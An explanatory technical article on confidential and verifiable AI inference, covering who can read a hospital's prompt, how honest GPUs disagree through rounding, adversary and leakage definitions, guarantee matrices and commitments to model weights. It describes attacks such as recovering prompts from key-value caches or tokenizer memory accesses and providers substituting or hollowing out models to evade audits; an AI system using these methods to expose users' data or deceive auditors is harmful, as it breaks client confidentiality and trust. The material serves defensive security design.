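# Confidential and Verifiable AI Inference: Adversary Models, Leakage and What Each Construction Guarantees

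## The parties, the secrets and the computation

In AI inference, a computer combines a user's input with the numbers a model learned in training (its weights) to produce an output. With large language models, this mostly happens on somebody else's computer, because the weights are too big for the user's own machine or because their owner does not release them. Confidential inference prevents the people who operate that computer from reading the input or the output. Verifiable inference lets somebody other than the operator check that the promised model produced the output. Engineers and cryptographers pursue these aims with processors that seal off part of their memory, computation on encrypted data, mathematical proofs about a computation, and spot checks. Each of these tools protects against some parties and requires trust in others.

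Suppose a hospital doctor wants a language model to read a patient note and list any dangerous drug interactions. The note contains the patient's name, diagnosis and medication. The hospital sends it to a company that runs the model on machines rented from a cloud provider.

### Who is involved

The hospital is the *client*. The company that runs the model and answers requests is the *provider*. The *model owner* trained the model and wants to keep the weights from being copied. The *host*, here the cloud company, controls the physical machine, its operating system and its hypervisor (the program that divides one machine among several virtual ones). The *chip vendor* makes the processors, and any protection built into a chip can be no stronger than the vendor's design and keys. *Co-tenants* share equipment with the hospital, either as other customers of the same cloud or as other clients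 of the provider whose requests run on the same chip. An outside *verifier*, such as an auditor or a regulator, may want to check the answer without having any right to see the note. The patient has the most to lose but has no contract with most of these parties.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, lists only three parties: model owner, data owner and "service provider". "Service provider" covers both a cloud that only rents out machines and a cloud that sells finished answers. These are different situations for the hospital, so it helps to distinguish the host from the provider. A host also involves more than one person. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) lists cluster administrators as attackers separately from cloud companies and other tenants.

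One company often holds several roles. Anthropic owns the Claude models and is also the provider when it serves them through its own interface. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, it also serves them through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, and it runs them on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. If Vertex AI answers a request on a TPU, Google is provider, host and chip vendor, so a promise that the provider cannot read the prompt rests on hardware that the provider designed. A hospital that runs a freely downloadable model on its own servers is client, provider and host, so most of the confidentiality and verification problems do not arise.

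### One request, step by step

The note leaves the hospital under *encryption in transit*. The hospital's computer and the receiving server agree on a fresh key through TLS, the protocol behind every https address. Anyone who taps the line gets encrypted bytes and can see their number and timing. The protection ends at the receiving server. In an ordinary service, that is the provider's front-end server, so the note is then readable in that server's memory, and in its logs if the provider keeps any. Pattern Labs and Anthropic contrast this arrangement with a design in which only a sealed area of the processor can decrypt the note.

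Next the provider's software rewrites the message. All chat models continue a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, and a *template* joins the messages into one sequence, with markers for who is speaking. The provider can put its own instructions in front, a *hidden prompt* that the client never sees. Templates can also add text that nobody typed. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the template of Meta's Llama-3.2 writes a date into the prompt. When test runs spanned two calendar days, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different answers on different GPUs for this reason alone. At this stage the hospital's secret and the provider's secret are both readable in main memory.

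A *tokenizer* then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary of around 100,000 entries. This doesn't hide the text, since anyone with the vocabulary can convert the numbers back. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes the next steps in vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. The request joins a queue, from which a scheduler picks several requests, usually from different clients, to run together as a *batch*. The program then copies their token numbers from main memory to the GPU, which does the heavy arithmetic.

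The GPU first runs the whole prompt through the model, a phase called *prefill*. Each token becomes a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and layer after layer transforms these vectors, mostly by multiplying them with matrices of weights. In the attention part of a layer, three such products turn the vector $x_i$ of token $i$ into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W_q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_k, \qquad v_i = x_i W_v.$$

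The layer compares the query with the keys of all tokens up to $i$. A softmax over the scores $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, gives shares $a_{ij}$ that add up to one, and token $i$ receives the weighted sum $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$. The formulas omit a rotation that encodes each token's position. The matrices $W$ are the model owner's secret, but they are unencrypted in GPU memory because ordinary arithmetic works only on the actual numbers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat full access to inputs, outputs and weights as a fixed requirement of inference. They set aside homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, as too immature for AI at scale.

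Vectors from deep inside the model can still reveal the note. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports that attackers recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama-3, with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100. Text recovered that accurately would probably still reveal a diagnosis.

The matrix products also account for most of the cost, and *quantization* is the usual way to reduce it. It stores the weights, and sometimes the intermediate values, in fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16. The model then needs less memory and moves less data between memory and processor, but its answers change slightly. When Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 on ordinary server processors, 8-bit numbers cut the waiting time per token almost in half compared with a 16-bit format.

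After prefill the model writes one token at a time, and the GPU keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in the *key-value cache* so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. By Gordic's formula, a block of 16 tokens in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 takes 64 KiB per layer, or 2 MiB over its 32 layers, so a note of 4,000 tokens fills about 500 MiB. Operators move caches of this size between machines and into cheaper storage. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shadow in the Cache* that they almost always do so in plaintext, even where the rest of the service runs in protected hardware. An attacker who has the cache and a copy of the weights can recover the prompt. At each position the attacker runs candidate tokens through the model, most likely first, and keeps the one whose cache entry is far closer to the stolen entry than the others are. If the weights are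 public, the host itself could do this.

The cached blocks also stay available after the hospital has its answer, until vLLM needs the space. vLLM recognizes a prompt that begins like an earlier one by using a *hash function*, which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, and with a strong function such as SHA-256 nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same string, so the string works as a fingerprint of the data. vLLM hashes each block of 16 tokens together with the hash of the block before it, and reuses the stored keys and values whenever the hashes match.

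*CachePrune* (2026) describes how a co-tenant can exploit this sharing. The co-tenant sends a guess at the hospital's prompt, and if the reply starts sooner than usual, the guessed text was already in the cache. Luo and colleagues consider such attacks impractical because the attacker must guess a whole block at once, and 16 positions with 100,000 possible tokens each make $10^{80}$ combinations. But that count applies only if the attacker knows nothing about the text. Hospital notes follow forms, so an attacker who knows the form and the patient's name may only have to try a list of diagnoses.

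The model uses the last token's vector to compute a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The *sampler* turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token, either always the most likely one (greedy decoding, or "temperature 0") or a random draw, often from a shortlist of the most likely. The program feeds the chosen token back into the model and repeats until the answer ends. It converts the token numbers to text, and the front-end server encrypts each piece and streams it to the hospital. By then the answer, which may well repeat the diagnosis, has been readable in GPU memory, in main memory and on the front-end server. An eavesdropper on the line sees encrypted packets whose sizes and timing follow those of the tokens.

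### Privacy without correctness, and the reverse

Even if the provider moves all of this into sealed hardware, so that neither it nor the host can read the note, the hospital still does not know which model answered. The sealed area may hold an older or smaller model, and the hospital cannot tell from a missed drug interaction whether the advertised model or a weaker one missed it. In a subtler case described in *API-TAIL* (2026), the provider bills for the advertised model but sends a fraction of requests to a substitute, which no single response reveals. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) orders such behavior by how hostile it is. An honest vendor may run different software. Others quietly lower the precision, use a pool of servers in which some deviate badly, or serve a different model under the requested name. The most hostile provider recognizes likely test questions and routes only those to the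 genuine model.

Answers also go wrong when nobody cheats. In August 2025 a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, as InfoQ (2025) reported from Anthropic's account. Misconfigured TPU servers corrupted outputs around the same time, and a compiler bug disrupted the sampler's shortlist of candidate tokens in another Claude model for almost two weeks. Checking only the weights would have missed the compiler bug and the misconfigured servers. An answer also depends on the template, sampler and software, which, together with the tokenizer, hidden prompt and number format, make up the *configuration*.

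In the opposite case, the provider delivers with each answer a convincing proof that the advertised weights, in the advertised configuration, produced it from this very note. The hospital can rely on the answer, but the provider computed on readable text, so it has the note, and the proof does not restrict what happens to the note afterwards. Chrapek and colleagues describe a scenario in which somebody steals health records that a cloud model processed for an insurer and trains another model on them, and outsiders then extract names, Social Security numbers and medical histories through ordinary queries. Checking the answer can even widen the exposure, because an auditor who verifies it by running the note through the model again has to read the note as well.

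### Hashes, trees and signatures

The auditor also needs something to check against, but the model owner will not hand out the weights. The owner can instead publish a hash of them, which fixes which weights are meant without revealing them. With a single hash of the whole file, checking any part means hashing all of it. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. The owner cuts the file into chunks, hashes each chunk, then hashes the results together in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. To show that a chunk belongs to the file, the owner supplies the chunk and the neighboring hash at each level up to the root. For a model of 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, cut into one-megabyte chunks, the owner supplies 18 hashes, or 576 bytes, along with the chunk.

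The holder of a private key can compute a *digital signature* on a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this private key signed exactly this message. The signature doesn't show that the message is true, since a provider can sign "model X wrote this" under the output of model Y. A signature is stronger evidence when it comes from a chip that reports which software it loaded, a procedure called attestation.

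### Why honest machines disagree

A verifier can rerun a request at temperature 0 and compare the hash of its answer with the hash of the provider's. In practice the hashes often differ even when everyone is honest.

The cause is rounding. Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits, and in BF16, the 16-bit format common for language models, neighboring values just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in which the order of addition changes the answer. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a result that rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds back to 1 again.

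Each number in a matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms. A GPU adds these terms in groups, and the grouping, which affects rounding, is chosen by the vendor's library according to the chip and the shape of the job. Cooper and colleagues ran seven identical test products through the standard library on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, and none gave the same bits on all three, even in a 32-bit format. The differences were at most a few millionths of the output's scale, but errors in BF16 are far larger, and they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. At one such point in the study by Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another run "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two outputs differed from that point on. Across twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, the accuracy of one small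 reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15%. On a larger set of mathematics problems it was about 1%, so a gap of several points on a short test is poor evidence that a provider swapped the model.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that the cause is batch size, which depends on how many other clients are sending requests. Its experiments are persuasive. The same matrix product, repeated a thousand times on one GPU, always gave the same bits. The company also asked a large Qwen model one question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and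 8 as "New York City". When the company made the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Other clients' requests can therefore change the hospital's answer, even if those clients never touch its data.

The fix lengthened a test job from 26 seconds to 42, and it works on only one type of machine. Cooper and colleagues got identical bits across their three GPU generations, but only for the model's plain matrix layers; attention and the sampler still ran on the old code. Neither remedy helps with a provider like Anthropic, which runs the same model on chips from three companies. A verifier of such a service has to accept answers that are close but not identical, and a lightly quantized copy of the model may be close enough to pass. *API-TAIL* calls this variety among honest providers the central obstacle to catching substitution. Its test uses only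 the returned text. In 13 of 16 settings, the test had at least a 69% chance of catching a provider that diverted 10% of requests, and it falsely accused honest services in up to 6.9% of audits.

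## How a security claim is specified: adversaries, leakage and the guarantee matrix

API-TAIL reports a detection rate for a provider that diverts every tenth request. That rate doesn't carry over to a provider that diverts one request in a hundred, or to one that recognizes auditors and always gives them the genuine model. A security claim therefore has to specify the adversary it holds against, what that adversary may still learn, and how often a false answer may pass.

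### Who misbehaves, and how far they can go

An *adversary model* states which parties may misbehave, what they control and what they cannot do. Adversaries differ in who they are, how they behave, how much access they have to the machine and how much computing power they have.

People often trust a company for one purpose and distrust it for another. In *NanoZK* (2026), a system that proves which model produced an answer, users trust the provider with the text of the prompt but not with the choice of model. Parties may also collude. Some protocols split the hospital's note between two companies so that neither can read it alone, but the companies can read it if they combine their parts. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI systems in use. Each rating applies to a specific adversary, defined by one of three levels of capability and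 one of four roles (developer, deployer, user or fine-tuner). Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of the twenty, but none was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

A *semi-honest* adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees. A *malicious* adversary may deviate from the protocol in any way. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) assumes that the server generating text from an encrypted prompt is semi-honest. If the server deviated, it could return arbitrary encrypted data and the client could not tell. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) designs proofs for the answers of commercial APIs and assumes a malicious provider, which may choose its own configuration, discard proofs and try again, and collude with other clients. The semi-honest assumption may suit a provider that has signed a contract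 and fears a lawsuit, but it leaves out model substitution, because a provider that swaps the model deviates from the protocol.

An adversary with *network* reach can read, delay and alter traffic. *Software* reach means control of programs on the machine, up to the operating system and hypervisor, which is the cloud company's position in the hospital example. *Firmware* reach extends to the code inside chips and circuit boards, and *physical* reach to the hardware itself. These labels need more detail, because two designs described as withstanding physical access may protect against different attacks. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) protects models that run on small devices such as sensors and cameras. Its threat model includes an attacker who holds the device and can copy its flash memory, but excludes side-channel attacks, deliberately induced faults and modification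 of the chip.

Most guarantees assume an adversary with limited computing power, because an unlimited one could try every key. A random mask does not need this assumption. In *FuseFSS* (2026), a protocol for computing on private data, the parties reveal $x + r$ instead of $x$, where $r$ is a secret, uniformly random number and the sum wraps around at a fixed limit. Whatever $x$ is, every value of the sum is equally likely, so no amount of computing can recover $x$ from it.

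The limit on an adversary's computing power also changes with time. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, accept a proof system that a large quantum computer could break, because they expect a financial audit to matter for only five to ten years. Medical records have to stay secret for longer than that, and an eavesdropper can store today's encrypted traffic until such a computer exists.

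### The cheater who wants to save money

A provider may have no interest in harming the hospital and still serve a cheaper model. Some designs therefore assume an *economically rational* adversary, which deviates only when that pays. The provider puts down a deposit, an auditor checks a random share of its answers, and the provider loses part of the deposit if an audit catches it. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) gives the usual condition for honesty in a single round:

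$$c\,\alpha\,S \ge \Delta,$$

where $c$ is the chance of an audit, $S$ the deposit, $\alpha$ the share of it that the provider loses and $\Delta$ the cost that cheating saves. Suppose a substitute model saves 0.2 cents per request, the auditor checks one request in a thousand, and the penalty is half the deposit. A deposit of $4 is then enough.

The paper shows that this condition does not secure a service that deals with the same provider repeatedly. One way it can fail is that penalties shrink the deposit. In the example, the deposit is $2 after one penalty, and unless the provider has to top it up, the expected penalty falls to 0.1 cents per request and cheating becomes profitable.

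The condition also assumes that an audit always detects the substitute. If an audit detects it only with probability $d$, the left side becomes $c\,d\,\alpha\,S$, and a near-perfect substitute with $d = 0.001$ raises the necessary deposit from $4 to $4,000. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) similarly finds that networks that audit by sampling outputs often need an impractically large deposit, so they have to rely heavily on the provider's reputation.

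Song lists the cheats that save a provider money. The provider can run a smaller or more heavily quantized model, skip layers, drop earlier turns of a conversation, cut the reasoning effort, accept a small model's draft tokens without checking them, or return a stored answer to a similar question. A provider that runs the full computation and then changes a few words of the answer saves nothing, and Song leaves this case out of scope. A rational provider has no reason to change the dose in the hospital's answer, but an intruder or a bribed employee might have one.

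### What the adversary may learn

No practical service hides everything about a request. A *leakage function* $L(x)$ lists what the adversary is allowed to learn about the input $x$. Confidentiality then means that the adversary learns nothing beyond this list, and cryptographers make that precise with a *simulator*, a program that receives $L(x)$ but never $x$ and tries to fake everything the adversary would see. Call the adversary's real observations $\mathrm{View}(x)$. The system is confidential with leakage $L$ if there is a simulator $S$ such that every *distinguisher* $D$, a program that looks at its input and outputs 0 or 1, satisfies

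$$\big|\Pr[D(\mathrm{View}(x)) = 1] - \Pr[D(S(L(x))) = 1]\big| \le \delta$$

for every $x$ and a very small $\delta$. If nobody can tell the fake from the real thing, then whatever an adversary works out from its observations, it could have worked out from $L(x)$ alone. In particular, two notes with the same leakage must look the same to it.

Kanpak and Unat give a complete example of a simulation proof. Their server sees the weights, its own random numbers, the client's public keys and the encrypted prompt. It computes everything else from these, so the rest of the run adds nothing to its view. The simulator generates fresh keys and encrypts zeros in place of the prompt. To show that the server cannot tell the difference, Kanpak and Unat replace the real ciphertexts with encryptions of zero one at a time. If an adversary can detect each replacement with advantage at most $a$, it can detect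 all $c$ of them together with advantage at most $c \cdot a$. For a prompt that fills 32 ciphertexts, the bound is $32a$, which is still negligible if $a$ is. The proof assumes that $a$ is negligible, which includes assuming that it is safe to publish an encryption of the secret key under itself. Nobody has derived the safety of publishing it from the standard lattice problem behind the scheme.

The server's permitted knowledge consists of the model's dimensions, the packing of the data, the length of the prompt, the number of tokens to generate and the schedule of operations that follows from these. For an ordinary chat request, a plausible list is

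$$L(x) = (\text{model name},\ n_{\text{in}},\ n_{\text{out}},\ t_0, t_1, \dots, t_{n_{\text{out}}}),$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of tokens in the prompt and the answer, $t_0$ is the arrival time of the request and $t_i$ is the time at which the $i$-th token leaves. Many services would have to add the client's account or network address.

A harmless-looking entry in the leakage list can reveal a medical fact. The answer "no dangerous interactions" is shorter than a list of six interactions, so an adversary who sees $n_{\text{out}}$ learns something about the patient. The definition permits this because $n_{\text{out}}$ is on the list. Kanpak and Unat avoid this leak by fixing the number of generated tokens before the run. The server wastes computation generating tokens past the end of the answer, which the client discards after decryption.

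Omitting one observation from the leakage $L$ can make a confidentiality claim false. *OTRO* (2026) examines language models inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area meant to stop the host from reading or altering its contents. The host can still see which parts of the tokenizer's tables the program accesses, which is enough to reconstruct the prompt exactly. The confidentiality claim is therefore false unless $L$ includes these accesses, but including them makes the claim worthless because $L(x)$ then contains the whole prompt. An ordinary API is likewise "confidential" against its provider if $L(x) = x$, so a confidentiality claim means little unless the reader knows what $L$ contains. *OTRO* hides the accesses but not the byte length, which it handles separately by sorting requests into length classes.

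The same definition can protect the provider from people who check its answers. Song lets the simulator see what an API already returns, including the number of hidden reasoning tokens and cache hits, plus the model's public identifier, public size limits and a log of outages. The weights, the number of layers, the number format and the hidden prompt must stay secret. If rounding errors sometimes prevent an honest provider from producing a proof, the missing proofs can also leak information, because the failures depend on hidden intermediate values. Song shows that any such failure rate above zero lets an observer tell different secrets apart after enough requests.

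### How often a false answer may pass

Integrity has its own definition. Let $f_W(x)$ be the answer that the weights $W$ give to the request $x$ in the promised configuration, and $y$ the answer that arrives. The guarantee is

$$\Pr[\text{verifier accepts and } y \ne f_W(x)] \le \varepsilon,$$

and $\varepsilon$ is the *soundness error*. If the sampler draws tokens at random, $f_W(x)$ has a definite value only once the random numbers are fixed too, which is why *NanoZK* covers only greedy decoding. A verifier that rejects everything has a soundness error of zero, so a useful claim also bounds how often it rejects honest answers. Song's target is at most one honest failure in about a million responses ($2^{-20}$).

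The bound can be *computational* or *statistical*. A computational bound holds as long as the adversary cannot solve some hard problem, such as finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. A statistical bound relies on the verifier's random choices and holds even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. If a verifier checks 3 of a model's 12 layers at random and the provider has tampered with one, the verifier finds it with probability 25%, so the soundness error is 75%. As *NanoZK* points out, the provider must commit to all the layers before it learns which ones the verifier will check, since otherwise it can tamper with the others without being caught. Many practical schemes combine the two kinds by randomly checking data that the provider has committed to with a hash.

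A *threshold* guarantee covers only answers that are wrong by more than a set amount. A verifier for language models practically has to allow some tolerance, because honest machines round differently. *VeriLLM* (2025) models this by assuming that honest results almost always lie within a distance $\rho$ of the true one. In such a scheme the condition $y \ne f_W(x)$ becomes $d(y, f_W(x)) > \rho$, so a dishonest result within $\rho$ of the true one always passes.

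By default, Song's guarantee covers only responses in which at least half the computation, weighted by compute required, falls outside the rounding tolerance, or at least half the tokens violate the sampling rule. The proof checks 105 random samples from each of three pools. If half of a pool is bad, all 105 samples miss the bad part with probability $2^{-105}$. Song assumes that the provider may try $2^{64}$ times, which raises the bound to about $2^{-41}$ for one pool, and claims a total error of at most $2^{-40}$.

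That probability is tiny, but it applies to a weak statement. A provider that replaces 49% of the tokens in every response always passes. Song replies that realistic cheats are coarse, since sending a request to a cheaper model makes all of its computation bad. This is persuasive for cheats meant to save money, but it doesn't help the hospital against somebody who changes one number in a dosage. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 691 samples per pool and about 6.6 times as much proving work, and a single altered token would still pass.

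### Secrets that leave through the answers

Weights need their own confidentiality goal because the service is meant to release information that depends on them. Kiri and colleagues consider a device that stores somebody else's model and runs it on the device's own sensor readings, and they distinguish two kinds of leakage. *Direct* leakage occurs when an attacker reads the weights, or anything computed from them, out of the device. Even an attacker who has taken over the device's ordinary software, the customer and the verifier must obtain nothing except the results and their accompanying proofs. *Indirect* leakage comes from the results themselves. An attacker who collects enough answers to well-chosen questions can train a copy of the model, and isolation cannot prevent this because the answers are supposed to leave the device.

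VECODI therefore limits the number of questions. The model's owner signs a token naming a customer and a maximum number of runs, and a small trusted program on the device counts runs and refuses requests beyond the maximum. In leakage-function terms, the attacker may know $q$ inputs and their answers after $q$ permitted runs. Isolation is meant to stop it from learning more, and the limit keeps $q$ small. How much of the model those answers reveal is a separate question, and VECODI leaves the choice of limit to the owner. The direct goal also covers only the part of the model that the owner decides to keep private.

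For integrity, Kiri and colleagues consider a different attacker, who wants a verifier to accept a forged result. The verifier must reject results that were never computed, or that came from a different device, a different model, or incomplete or altered code. It must do this without seeing the sensor data, which could be an image of the device's owner. These guarantees assume that the small trusted program has no bugs, and the guarantee for the results also fails if the much larger inference program has one.

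### The guarantee matrix

These definitions cover separate properties, and a construction often provides one without another. Homomorphic encryption hides the prompt but gives no integrity, as Chrapek and colleagues note, while trusted hardware offers some of both without formal guarantees of the same kind. A *guarantee matrix* lists constructions as rows and properties as columns, and the columns here are:

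- **Prompt and output confidentiality:** what parties other than the client learn about the request and the answer.
- **Weight confidentiality:** what parties other than the model owner learn about the weights.
- **Right model and configuration:** whether the promised weights and configuration were in use.
- **Correct computation:** whether the answer follows from them and from this request.
- **Who can check, and when:** whether the client, an auditor or anybody can verify the claim, and whether they can do so before acting on the answer.

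The two integrity columns are separate because the right model can still compute wrongly, as Anthropic's compiler bug showed.

Published comparisons often fill such tables with ticks. *NanoZK* gives homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation (protocols that split the data among several parties) a joint tick for hiding the prompt from the provider. Multi-party computation hides the prompt only if the computing parties do not collude, a condition that Scaramuzza and colleagues include in a column for trust assumptions. *TensorCommitments* (2026) gives a tick for privacy to both its own method and zkLLM, which produces a zero-knowledge proof of the whole inference. *TensorCommitments* needs 98.6 milliseconds to produce its evidence, while zkLLM needs 803 seconds, but the two do not give the same guarantee. *TensorCommitments* states among its limitations that it does not prove full correctness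 of the inference, and it warns that partial verification can create a false sense of security.

Each cell in the matrix gives the adversary the construction tolerates, the assumption it relies on, and the leakage or error that remains. A cell contains "none" where there is no protection. Two baselines show the format.

| Construction | Prompt and output confidentiality | Weight confidentiality | Right model and configuration | Correct computation | Who can check, and when |
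|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encrypted API | Malicious network attacker; relies on TLS and the server's certificate; leaks sizes and timing. Against provider and host: none | Malicious client; relies on the provider's and host's access controls; leaks what the answers reveal. Against host: none | None | None; TLS only prevents changes in transit | Nobody, for a single answer |
| Client re-executes the provider's answer with an open model | Same as the encrypted API, because the provider still reads the prompt | Not applicable, because the weights are public | Malicious provider; relies on the client knowing the full configuration and the seed; close variants may pass | Malicious provider; relies on the same knowledge and on the client's own machine; some tokens have more than one acceptable value | The client, or anyone with the weights, request and seed; after the answer, at the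 cost of another run |

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) estimates that about 2% of tokens still have two acceptable values when the verifier re-executes the inference and knows the random seed. In a 500-token answer, a dishonest provider could therefore choose between two values at about ten places. The paper cautions that real services may not fit this simple model closely.

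The second row does not apply to closed models because, as Song observes, the client does not have the weights, the full input text or the seed.

A cell can list an adversary, an assumption and an error and still overstate the guarantee. Suppose a provider publishes a hash of its secret weights as a commitment and proves for each answer that the committed model produced it. The cell for whether the right model was used might read "malicious provider; relies on the proof system; error $2^{-40}$". *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) shows how a provider could meet this guarantee and still cheat. The provider declares a large model but fills much of it with zeros or other structured weights that need almost no computation. In a typical language model each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so a layer of zeros changes nothing and the provider can skip it. The proof is valid because the committed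 model produced the answer, but the client has paid for a large model and received only a small model's worth of computation. The cell must also include the assumption that a trusted party has confirmed that the committed weights are the advertised model.

Proofs made for an audit have a similar gap, which Scaramuzza and colleagues call the deployment integrity gap. The proof covers the model the company committed to, but the company could serve its customers a different one. An accurate cell would read "malicious provider; relies on the proof system and on an independent check of the committed weights; error $2^{-40}$, for the audited answers only".

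## Committing to the model and its configuration

A verifier can check that an answer came from the advertised model only if the provider has fixed that model beforehand. The provider does this by publishing a *commitment*, a short value that binds it to specific data and may also keep the data secret.

### Binding and hiding

A commitment scheme takes a message $m$ and a random number $\rho$ and returns $\mathrm{com} = \mathrm{Commit}(m; \rho)$. To open the commitment, the owner reveals $m$ and $\rho$, and the verifier recomputes $\mathrm{com}$. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) requires two properties. The scheme is *binding* if nobody with realistic computing power can open the same $\mathrm{com}$ to two different messages, and *hiding* if $\mathrm{com}$ reveals nothing about the message.

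A bare SHA-256 hash is binding, but it doesn't hide a message that somebody can guess. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, show this for gateways, which are services such as OpenRouter that pass a client's request to one of several providers. Their gateway issues a receipt that contains a hash of the request. An adversary who knows the request is one of two candidates can hash both and see which matches, without finding a collision or breaking any encryption. The gateway's operator, who stores the hospital's receipts, could fill in the hospital's form with one diagnosis after another and hash each version. The receipt also contains a hash of the answer, and "no dangerous interactions" is easy to guess. Wang and Tian keep both hashes in the receipt and include them in the leakage function, so their confidentiality theorem is correct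 but doesn't protect the hospital against this guessing.

The usual remedy is a *salt*. The committer publishes $H(\rho \,\|\, m)$, where $\rho$ is 256 random bits, and gives $\rho$ only to people who may open the commitment. An adversary would then have to guess $\rho$ along with the diagnosis.

The drawback of salting a hash of model weights is that outsiders can't check whether the provider copied an open model. If a provider publishes an unsalted hash of weights it calls proprietary, anyone can compare it with the hashes of popular open models. An open model needs no salt, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving which model produced a text, uses a plain Merkle root that anyone can recompute from the downloaded weights.

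### Building the commitment

The provider first needs a *canonical serialization*, a rule that turns the model into exactly one string of bytes. Without one, two honest parties who store the same tensors in a different order get different hashes. Worse, a sloppy rule can give two different models the same string. The string must include the number format, because the byte 01000000 means 64 as an 8-bit integer and 2 in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. It must also include the length of each field, because otherwise "ab" followed by "c" produces the same bytes as "a" followed by "bc". Song commits to the raw bits of the deployed weights, together with their scales and the rules for interpreting them.

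The provider then cuts the string into chunks and builds a Merkle tree over them. Each chunk gets its own salt, because opening one chunk reveals the hash of its neighbor, and an outsider who suspects that the neighbor comes from a particular open model could confirm it. Song combines three roots and a further salt $\varsigma$ into a single identifier:

$$\mathsf{model\_id} = H(\varsigma,\ C_W,\ C_{\text{raw}},\ C_{\text{cfg}}).$$

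$C_{\text{raw}}$ fixes the deployed bits, $C_W$ the integers that later proofs use in their calculations, and $C_{\text{cfg}}$ the parts that change often, such as hidden prompts and the sampling key. A proof published once with the identifier shows that the integers follow from the deployed bits. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model, generating this proof took about an hour on a consumer GPU, and checking it took a minute on a CPU. The provider also has to store up to 64 bytes per parameter for later proofs, which would be about 4.5 terabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model.

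Solberg wants a registry to publish the commitment to the weights along with the model's release, plus a second hash that covers every other constant, such as scaling exponents and lookup tables. The client must never get either value from the server that answers its requests, because a server that supplies the second hash can choose the tables. A public registry also stops a provider from giving each client a different commitment and serving each a different model.

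To open a part, the provider reveals a chunk, its salt and the neighboring hashes up to the root. Repeated openings can leak the weights of a closed model. In Solberg's system, an error-correcting code expands a column of $2^{23}$ weights to $2^{24}$ values, any half of which determine the whole column. Each proof opens every column at 153 random places and reveals four values at each, so anyone who collects about 19,000 proofs can reconstruct all the weights. Solberg therefore restricts the system to open models. Song proves that every hash-based scheme of this kind eventually leaks the model in the same way if it keeps opening the same encoded weights in public. Song avoids the problem by checking the opened values inside a zero-knowledge proof, so the verifier never sees them.

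### What else the provider must fix

A commitment to the weights alone leaves the provider many ways to change the answer.

| Item | What the provider could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Cut the text differently, so that the same weights receive different token numbers |
| Template | Change the markers for who is speaking, or insert text |
| Hidden prompt | Swap in instructions that make answers shorter and cheaper |
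| Number format | Round the committed weights to 4 bits and run the result |
| Adapters | Load small sets of extra weights on top of the committed ones and so retrain the model's behavior |
| Sampling rule and key | Use a different temperature or shortlist, or repeat the random draws until a convenient answer appears |
| Stop rules | Cut answers off early |
| Software version | Run faster but less accurate code |

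Solberg's system shows how much the number format matters. To make proofs possible, it converts the open model Qwen2.5-32B to integer arithmetic and commits to the converted version. On a standard text sample, the converted model's most likely next token matched the 16-bit original's at only 86.3% of positions. A client who saw the name "Qwen2.5-32B" beside this commitment would get a model noticeably different from the original, and Solberg says anyone who deploys the system must report the difference.

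FlashProve-Next has probably the fullest published list of what a provider should commit to, though it is only a proposal in a preprint by one independent researcher, Song. The configuration has fourteen parts: the weights, number formats, computation graph, tokenizer, input preprocessing, templates, hidden text that the provider injects, sampling rule, sampling key, a compiler that restricts output to a format requested by the client, stop rules, a cost table, a rounding contract and a list of capabilities. It includes the cost table because Song's checks weight each piece of computation by its cost. A provider that could change the table for each answer could assign almost no cost to the layers it skipped.

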